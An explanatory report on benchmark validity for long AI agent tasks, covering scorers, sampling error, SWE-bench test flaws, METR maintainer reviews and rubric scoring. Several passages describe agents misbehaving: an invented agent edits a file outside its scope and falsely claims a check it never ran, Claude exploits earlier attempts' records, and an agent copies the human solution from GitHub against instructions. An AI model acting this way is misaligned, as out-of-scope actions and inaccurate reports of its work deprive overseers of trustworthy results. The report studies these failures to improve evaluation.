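# How well benchmark scores capture safety-relevant properties of AI systems on long, realistic tasks

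## What a score on a long task is supposed to measure

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Testers used to evaluate language models mainly with short questions that had known answers. They now also give agents jobs that would take a skilled person hours or days, such as repairing a program or breaking into a practice network. Each attempt gets a score, and AI companies, regulators and forecasters use these scores to argue about how capable the systems are and how much harm they could do.

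The score depends on the harness and the scorer as well as the model. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during the test. Each run produces a trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, including every tool call and its result. The scorer, which turns the finished run into a score, may be test code, a rubric (a list of written criteria), another language model or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example of how much the harness and the scorer can affect the result. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found that the scorer rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had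 random results nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and made the harness less restrictive, the same model scored 95%.

Several more steps lie between a score and a claim about risk. The scorer gives each run a task score, such as "pass" or 0.8. Testers combine the task scores into an aggregate for the model, usually a percentage but sometimes a time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate). Aggregates for successive models form a trend. Finally, someone cites the aggregate or the trend in a claim about risk, for instance that a model is still too weak to carry out a cyberattack alone. Each step loses information. For example, an agent that always passes the same half of the tasks and an agent that passes every task half the time can both have an aggregate of 50%.

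### A payment bug and four verdicts

An invented example shows how much a score can depend on the scorer. An online shop sometimes charges customers twice because its software repeats a charge when its connection to the card processor drops. An agent has to stop the double charges without changing anything outside the payments folder. The task would take a skilled programmer about three hours.

The agent's fix works, and all 12 unit tests (small programs that automatically check the code's behaviour) pass. But the agent also edits a settings file that is outside the payments folder and shared by the whole shop. In its closing report, it says it tried the fix on the card processor's test system, but the trajectory contains no such step.

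| Scorer | What the scorer works from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The changed code | Pass: 12 of 12 |
| Rubric, applied by a language model | The changed code and the closing report | 0.8: 8 of 10 criteria met |
| Human reviewer | The same, plus knowledge of the project | Send back: the fix is good, the settings edit has to go |
| Conduct check | The whole trajectory | Fail: one edit out of scope, one check claimed but never run |

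The agent fails two of the rubric's criteria because it goes outside the payments folder and doesn't add a new test for dropped connections. One of the eight criteria it meets is that the report states how the agent checked its fix. The report's statement is false, but a scorer with only the code and the report can't tell. The reviewer can't tell either, and objects only to the settings file. Objections like this lead reviewers to reject many patches that pass their tests.

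All four scorers worked correctly. The tests, the rubric and the reviewer each give an outcome score, which is based only on what the agent produced. The conduct check gives a conduct score, which is based on what the agent did along the way. Which verdict to use depends on what someone wants to know about the agent.

### The properties behind the score

One question is whether an agent has a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. The unit tests are probably the best of the four scorers for this type of question. The agent's untidy conduct doesn't weaken the conclusion that it can repair payment code.

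Whether the agent can work unsupervised is a different matter. The shop's owner would have to accept the patch without going over it, and here the reviewer's verdict and the conduct check count for more than the tests. Two narrower properties feed into this one: whether the agent stays within its authorised scope, and whether it reports its work honestly. Anthropic's guide advises testers to grade what an agent produced in preference to the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers never thought of. That seems right for capability. For scope and honesty, the path is most of the evidence. (The guide itself suggests that coding tests often benefit from a second scorer that reads the trajectory.)

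A score should also measure the agent's reliability, but a single run gives almost no information about it. If an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts, Anthropic calculates the chance that three attempts all succeed as 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The 98% figure matters to an attacker who can try again, while the 42% figure matters to a shop that gives the agent free access to its payment system.

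These properties involve both capability and propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes as what a system can do and what it tends to do. Regulators need information about both. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must look beyond capabilities for sources of these risks. According to the law firm BCLP, the code's examples of capabilities include offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight, and its examples of propensities include unreliable performance and "lawlessness".

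The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in psychological testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b the task's difficulty, a the sharpness of the change from likely failure to likely success, and σ the S-shaped logistic function. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so they give each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂ and make the chance of success proportional to

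σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

which is high only when the propensity θ lies between the limits. In the shop, an agent too timid to edit anything leaves the bug in place, and an agent too bold rewrites the shared settings.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards either extreme of a propensity. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. This is encouraging, but the propensity tests were deliberately easy three-option questions on topics such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Such questions are very different from three hours of work on a payment system.

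Their complaint about existing propensity scores applies more directly to long tasks. Such scores often mix propensity with capability when the test situations differ in difficulty. An agent that never touches the shared settings file may be respecting the limits set on it, or it may not be capable enough to find the file. A low count of violations fits either explanation, but only the first gives any reason to expect the count to stay low in a stronger model.

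Failures on capability tests are ambiguous too. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. A model that genuinely passes a test has the capability, but a model that has it can still fail because of a poor prompt, a missing tool or a faulty task. According to Anthropic, a 0% pass rate over many attempts is more often a sign of a broken task than of an incapable agent. So a low score supports a claim of safety only if the testers put real effort into elicitation, which means providing the prompts, tools and computing power that bring out a model's best performance.

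### Validity and reliability of the measurement

A measurement is reliable if repeating the same test gives about the same number, which is a separate matter from whether the agent is reliable. Construct validity is whether the number reflects the property that people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon.

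A measurement can be highly reliable without being valid. The shop's 12 unit tests will give the same result for the same patch every time, so they are almost perfectly reliable. But they have poor validity as a measure of whether the agent can work unsupervised, because neither the settings file nor the false claim affects their results. A human reviewer's assessment might be more valid but less consistent.

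Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, describes the problem as two links, one between the measurement and the thing measured, and another between that thing and what people care about. Reliability governs the first link and construct validity the second. If both links are weak but positive, a higher score still makes it likely that one system is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better. Lewis gives the example of a maths test on which one person gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4. Nobody would seriously conclude that the first person is 50% better at maths.

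### Short questions against long tasks

The older kind of test consists of many short, independent questions and is scored by the share answered correctly. The best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from genetics to international law. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Progress then mostly stopped, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating.

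A battery of this kind has advantages. A wrong answer on genetics doesn't make the next question on law any harder, and answering has no effect on the outside world. Each question has an answer key, and a mistake in the key affects the score on only that question.

The steps of a long task depend on one another. If an agent needs 100 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, it has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of finishing, or about 37%. If it notices and fixes half of its mistakes, the chance is about 61%. A long-task score is therefore partly a measure of recovery from error, which a battery of separate questions hardly measures. The final score also doesn't distinguish an agent that rarely makes mistakes from one that makes them constantly and fixes them afterwards, a difference that matters to anyone considering giving an agent unsupervised access to a payment system.

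Actions in a long task also have side effects. For example, the shop's settings file stays changed after the run. One run can affect another. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left by earlier attempts.

A long task may not have an answer key. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The agent failed the test as written, although Anthropic thought its solution was better for the customer.

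The main reason for using long tasks is that they are closer to real work than MMLU is. But as Lee points out, benchmark tasks tend to be well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In most jobs, the goals shift, other people hold the missing information, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

### What thirty tasks can tell

Long tasks also cost a great deal to build and run. METR, a research group that times human programmers on its tasks, pays them at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Because of this expense, there are fewer long tasks. MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, has 75 tasks.

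The price of a small sample is easy to calculate. For tasks scored pass or fail, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error (the typical distance between the measured success rate and the true one) as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the success rate and n the number of independent tasks. At a success rate of 50%, 1,000 items give a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and 30 tasks give about 9. The usual 95% interval is nearly two standard errors on either side. On 1,000 items the result is then 50% give or take 3 points. On 30 tasks it is 50% give or take 18.

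Comparing two agents on the same tasks helps somewhat, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. But even if their task scores correlate at 0.5, the difference between them on 30 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 15-point lead could easily be luck.

Running every task several times helps too. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 1. Four runs per task halve the variance, and more runs can remove at most two thirds of it. With 30 tasks, even unlimited runs would only bring the standard error from 9 points to a little over 5. The remaining error comes from the choice of tasks, and only more tasks can reduce it.

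Even these figures understate the uncertainty in small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 items and found that the standard formula usually gives intervals that are too narrow. At 100 items, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The problem is most obvious at extreme scores. If an agent passes all 30 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, whereas the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, extends down to about 89%.

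The formula also assumes the tasks are independent, and tasks from the same source often aren't. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Scores on 40 tasks drawn at random had a typical spread of 7.1 points. When the 40 tasks came from only two projects, 20 from each, the spread rose to 9.0, and Qiu calculates that such a set measures a score about as precisely as 26 random tasks would.

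A small set of long tasks can still be useful. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks when a team is still making large changes to its agent, since large effects show up in small samples. Thirty tasks can separate an agent that succeeds 20% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time. They are poorly suited to detecting whether a model's success rate has risen from 50% to 60%, and a risk threshold may well fall in a gap of that size.

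### How often benchmark makers check validity

Adding more tasks would reduce the statistical error but would not improve validity. Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark developers handle validity. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers chose and assessed the final 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

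Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with many possible meanings or no clear one. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example and often found this problem in alignment benchmarks. Papers treated the target as a composite of several abilities in 61.2% of cases. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching against a known answer contributed to the score in 81.3%, and 17.1% used a language model as a scorer. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

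The review's exact percentages deserve little weight, because when a second reviewer reassessed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its coverage is a more important limit here. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends in 2024. Since exact matching is so common in the benchmarks it covers, the review mostly describes tests made of short questions, and we can't assume its percentages apply to the long-task tests now in use. If anything, the weaknesses it found may be worse in those tests, because "can work unsupervised" is at least as contestable as "harmlessness" and is certainly a composite.

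Bean and colleagues recorded what benchmark makers wrote about validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested it by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checking whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in the same order. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly did. Benchmarks with safety labels such as refusal and bias often agreed only weakly, and for some pairs, models that ranked higher on one benchmark tended to rank lower on the other. The rankings on one widely reported social bias benchmark were closer to those on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks.

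Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge predicted their agreement better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several different things. To save computing power, they also left out every task with more than one turn, so it remains open whether two long-task tests of the same property, such as staying in scope, would agree any better.

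## Scoring by unit tests

Unit tests, the first of the four scorers in the shop example, are also the scorer for SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users of these projects report a bug or request a feature in a post called an issue. A programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of code changes, and the project's maintainers either merge it into the main code or ask for changes.

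### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the new tests on the code before and after applying the human fix, and threw out every case in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, an agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It doesn't receive the tests. When the agent finishes, the harness applies its patch (the changes it made to the code) and runs two groups of tests:

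- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch solves the problem in the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix. They check whether the patch has broken anything that used to work.

Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check existing behaviour. A patch has to pass all of them, so one that fixes the bug but breaks an old feature gets the same score as an empty patch.

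Some of these tests were unfair. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague issue descriptions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Developers estimated that fewer than 10% of the 500 tasks would take more than an hour, so the tasks are at the short end of what this report covers.

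The developers rated how badly each task's tests rejected valid solutions. They had no matching scale for tests that accept invalid ones, only a free-text box for other problems. These are two different errors. In a false pass, an incorrect patch passes the tests. In a false failure, a correct patch fails them. If an agent's patches are correct on a share c of tasks, the tests fail a share f of the correct patches, and they pass a share w of the incorrect ones, the score is

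S = c(1 − f) + (1 − c)w.

Suppose 60% of an agent's patches are correct, and the tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 15% of wrong ones. The score is then 54% + 6% = 60%, which matches the true rate even though 12% of the verdicts are wrong. With the same tests, an agent whose patches are correct 30% of the time scores 37.5%, and one whose patches are correct 90% of the time scores 82.5%. These tests overrate weak agents and underrate strong ones, so progress looks slower than it is.

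False passes are the bigger worry for someone who wants to use an agent's work without checking it, while false failures matter more when someone cites a low score as evidence that a model isn't dangerous.

### Incorrect patches that pass

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) presents PatchDiff, a tool that picks out suspicious patches from those that passed the tests. A manual check of 30% of the suspicious patches found 22 incorrect ones. This implies that about 11.0% of all passing patches are incorrect, and that scores were 6.4 points too high on average. For half of the 22, running all of the developers' own tests wouldn't have exposed the error.

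Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used language models to write stronger tests. They first added tests for code that was relevant to the fix but that no existing test ran. Then they produced deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and wrote further tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

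One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The human-written fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The stronger test uses other kinds of value, such as a number, and those patches fail.

A maintainer would probably want the conversion, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. The stronger test may therefore require something nobody asked for. Yu and colleagues used language models to loosen tests that were tied too closely to the human fix, but some patches they rejected may still be acceptable.

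The estimates of 11% and 20% come from different agents and methods. An earlier project, UTBoost, strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks and lowered the top score by one point. Researchers seem to find more false passes the more thoroughly they check, so the true rate is hard to determine.

### Working patches that nobody would merge

A patch can do what the issue asks and still be unusable without changes. METR's August 2025 *Research Update* covers 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis. The issues came from METR's trial of developer productivity and had taken the projects' own developers 20 minutes to four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours.

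METR gave the issues to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its patches passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge, although four had passed the tests.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
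| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only one of the four passing patches was a false pass in the ordinary sense, with a fault in its core functionality. The other three had problems that the tests were never meant to detect. In one case, the agent wrote a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji. It works the same way as the human version, and METR describes the 26 test cases as very thorough. But the agent didn't use a function the project already had, and the tests and documentation it wrote fell short.

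METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to repair that patch. The average estimate was 42 minutes for all 15 patches and 26 minutes for the four that passed, which is about a third of the time the original developers took to fix a whole issue. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they didn't come from the developers who fixed the issues.

Four passing patches is also a very small sample. If half of all such patches were ready to merge, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four would be. Both projects have unusually high standards, and METR used a basic harness. The study shows that a patch can pass the tests without being ready to merge, but it gives little idea of how often this happens.

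### Four maintainers and 296 patches

To measure the gap, METR ran a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) ("PR" is short for pull request). METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, to review 296 AI patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

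The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged in the past, without telling them which patches were human. The maintainers may sometimes have guessed from the style or recognised an old fix. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, a problem that all four passing patches had in the earlier study. The main analysis counts every patch that failed the automated tests as rejected.

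The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had originally been merged. So a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. METR corrects for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. If the maintainers accept patches for 34% of a model's tasks, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no correction, because all the human patches pass the tests.

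After this adjustment, the tests gave scores 24.2 points higher than the maintainers did (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points higher without it. These figures imply that the five models averaged about 58% by the tests and 23% by the maintainers, or 33% by the maintainers after the adjustment.

The adjustment is right if the maintainers reject 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they do accept some bad ones, the adjustment makes the agents look better than they are. The 68% also has a standard error of about 7 points, because it comes from a sample of 47 patches, and METR's error bars leave this out. The average gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The gap is still real, because the figure would have to fall to about 39% for it to disappear.

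METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met a standard at this level. The agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so maintainers' fussiness over finishing touches can't explain most of the gap.

Maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch: it didn't solve the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more accepted patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly solving the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

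Some of these reasons matter more for safety than others. A patch that doesn't solve the issue or breaks other code is dangerous to merge without review. Poor style usually does less immediate harm, though it can make later mistakes harder to find.

The evidence on trends is weaker. METR's figures imply scores rose by about 28 points a year when graded by the tests and 18 when graded by the maintainers after adjustment. The table gives the difference between the two sets of scores in level and in yearly gain, with standard errors in brackets. A negative number in the last column means the maintainers' scores rose faster.

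| Data | Gap in score, points | Difference in gain, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| State-of-the-art models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The score gap holds in every row. The main estimate of the difference in trend, 9.6 points a year, is less than twice its standard error, so it isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Including only models that were state of the art at release removes GPT-5 and lowers the estimate to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with almost any trend. The sign reverses for scikit-learn. METR treats the slower trend as only weak evidence.

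The choice of scorer has an even larger effect on time horizons. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when its work is scored by unit tests and about 8 minutes when it is scored by maintainers. Both estimates are uncertain because few SWE-bench tasks are long.

METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after getting comments. METR put little effort into elicitation and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked on old issues, without the automated checks they would normally have. A low merge rate therefore isn't evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

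### Did merge rates stop rising?

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post about METR's data, draws a much stronger conclusion, that language models haven't improved at programming for over a year. It compares three descriptions of the five merge rates: a rising line, a single step up around the end of 2024, and no change. The post fits each description to four of the models and checks how well it predicts the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. The average squared error is lowest for no change (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the line (0.0129).

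The differences are small. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, and these come from only five models.

The method also puts a rising line at a disadvantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the next model in the set, and the other four came out within about seven months of one another. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet is left out, predicting its merge rate means extending the line far beyond the remaining data. Even if progress followed a straight line and each merge rate had the same amount of random error, this one prediction would account for about half of the line's expected squared error.

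METR reports a large increase in accepted patches between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the clearest improvement in the data. If "no change" were the best description, there would have been no step in 2024 either, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been as good as the models that followed it. Since the comparison misses this large increase, it can't rule out smaller ones.

There may well have been a smaller improvement. If the adjusted merge rate rose by 18 points a year, it would rise by about 11 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 95 issues, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 9 points, or a little less because they attempted the same issues. METR's data are therefore consistent with both steady improvement during 2025 and none.

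Commenters on a cross-post of *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the set of models mixes flagships with cheaper ones and stops at Claude Sonnet 4.5. The blog post acknowledges in a postscript that newer models may be better, but says that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's later audits focused more on the opposite error. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

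- For 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of one particular solution. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A correct patch that uses any other name fails.
- For 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for things the issue didn't ask for. One human pull request had fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
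- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI chose tasks on which a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The figure amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%. If all 82 were impossible, no agent could score above about 84% without cheating. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the tests may have caused much of the apparent slowdown near the top.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly specify, and in its written reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled which version of Django introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce human fixes or details of task descriptions from memory. On tasks with unfair tests, a higher score may mean that the answer was in the model's training data.

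This audit is also relevant to METR's decision to count every test failure as a rejection. METR checked that decision on 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, which would shrink METR's adjusted gap from 24 points to about 12.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken, and a separate review by human engineers classed 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes an informal outside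 audit that estimated 15–24% of tasks to be unsolvable.

Some of the broken tasks cause false failures, but OpenAI found that others had tests with such low coverage that incomplete fixes could pass. This was the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers.

The best result on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every sound task would score about 70%, so at least about 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken ones. Weak tests and answers that models had seen before may both explain part of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

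### The same errors in other benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for finding such problems. It separates outcome validity, which means that a positive result shows that the agent completed the task, from task validity, which means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. SWE-bench Verified falls short on outcome validity when an incorrect patch passes. For unit tests, the checklist includes having people verify the tests and measuring their quality, for instance by how much of the code they run.

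Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, which used several kinds of automatic scoring. Seven had problems with outcome validity and seven with task validity. These problems made some scores too high and others too low. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or layout in memory, and overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In the web-browsing part of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks, and one agent's score was 28 points too low.

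CVE-Bench, a dangerous-capability test of whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications, had a similar flaw. For one type of attack, its scorer checked for a `SLEEP` command in the database's log. The command could appear there without running, so agents could pass without carrying out the attack. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, shows how hard it is to score restraint. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing at all therefore scores 38%, more than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o.

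### Scope, side effects and false claims

Better tests would reduce false passes and false failures, but they would still check only what the finished code does. Pass-to-pass tests catch a side effect only if a test already exists for the behaviour that changed. The average SWE-bench project has 438,000 lines of code, and the tests for one task can cover only part of what a patch might affect. Of the 22 incorrect patches in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, three fixed the issue but also changed the program's behaviour unnecessarily.

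Testers can check for some changes outside an agent's scope. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks which compare the final state of a system also check the parts that should not have changed. In the shop, comparing all files outside the payments folder would have revealed the edit to the settings file. Testers would have to decide beforehand which changes are legitimate, which is easy for one folder but harder for a two-day task across several systems.

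How an agent reached its result is harder to check with unit tests. In its August 2025 study, METR told the agent not to look at any code beyond the version it had received. In several runs, the agent nevertheless found the human solution on GitHub. METR discovered this by checking the runs, and excluded the affected ones. The unit tests would have given the same result whether the agent had written the solution or found it.

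METR had also told the agent to include in its pull request evidence that the patch worked and the output of its own checks. Neither the unit tests nor METR's five review categories covered whether such statements were true, so an agent could invent the output, as in the shop example, and lose no marks. Comparing files also would not reveal that an agent had sent customers' card details to an outside server while it worked.

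## Rubrics and partial credit

A rubric can cover requirements that are hard to unit test, such as writing clear documentation or asking the user before a risky step. The scorer decides whether the agent has met each criterion, and a formula combines these decisions into a task score. Under most rubrics, an agent that meets only some criteria gets partial credit.

### Who writes the criteria

The people who design a task usually write its rubric too. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI researchers, practitioners and software developers write the 138 tasks in *AgencyBench*, mostly in programming and research. For each task they specified the request, the files the agent should deliver and the criteria for judging them. Four other experts reviewed the tasks and sent back any they disagreed on for revision.

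*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records, a policy document and an email that arrives while it is working. A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning the software from tutorials and manuals. A coding agent then turned each rubric into automatic checks. Two people did each task to see whether the rubric covered the main work, and several AI agents attempted it, which exposed further gaps.

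The finished rubrics have an average of 27 criteria. Code checks most of them by inspecting the files and applications as the agent left them, and a model judge accounts for only 11.5% of the total score. Unlike in SWE-bench, an agent earns partial credit for meeting only some of the criteria.

### PaperBench's tree of criteria

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in April 2025, has the most elaborate rubrics. It tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, which takes human experts at least several days per paper. Its developers spent several weeks writing each paper's rubric with one of that paper's authors.

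Each rubric is a tree. At the top is a single requirement, that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. This divides into the separate contributions, and those divide into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 of these smallest criteria, or "leaves", an average of 416 per paper. There are three kinds:

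- Code development: the source code appears to implement something correctly.
- Execution: a particular experiment actually ran.
- Result match: the output reproduces a particular finding from the paper.

For the last two, the testers run the agent's script on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

A leaf scores 1 or 0. Each requirement above it gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it,

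s = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is the score of one part and wᵢ its weight. The weights reflect how important the parts are relative to one another, and not how difficult they are. The calculation works its way up the tree, and the number at the top is the score for the paper.

Suppose a paper has two contributions, A with weight 3 and B with weight 1. Each has one criterion for code (weight 1), one for execution (weight 1) and one for results (weight 2). The agent writes correct code for both, gets only A's experiment to run, and reproduces neither result. A then scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and B scores 1/4 = 0.25. The paper's score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25)/4, or about 44%, even though the agent reproduced neither result.

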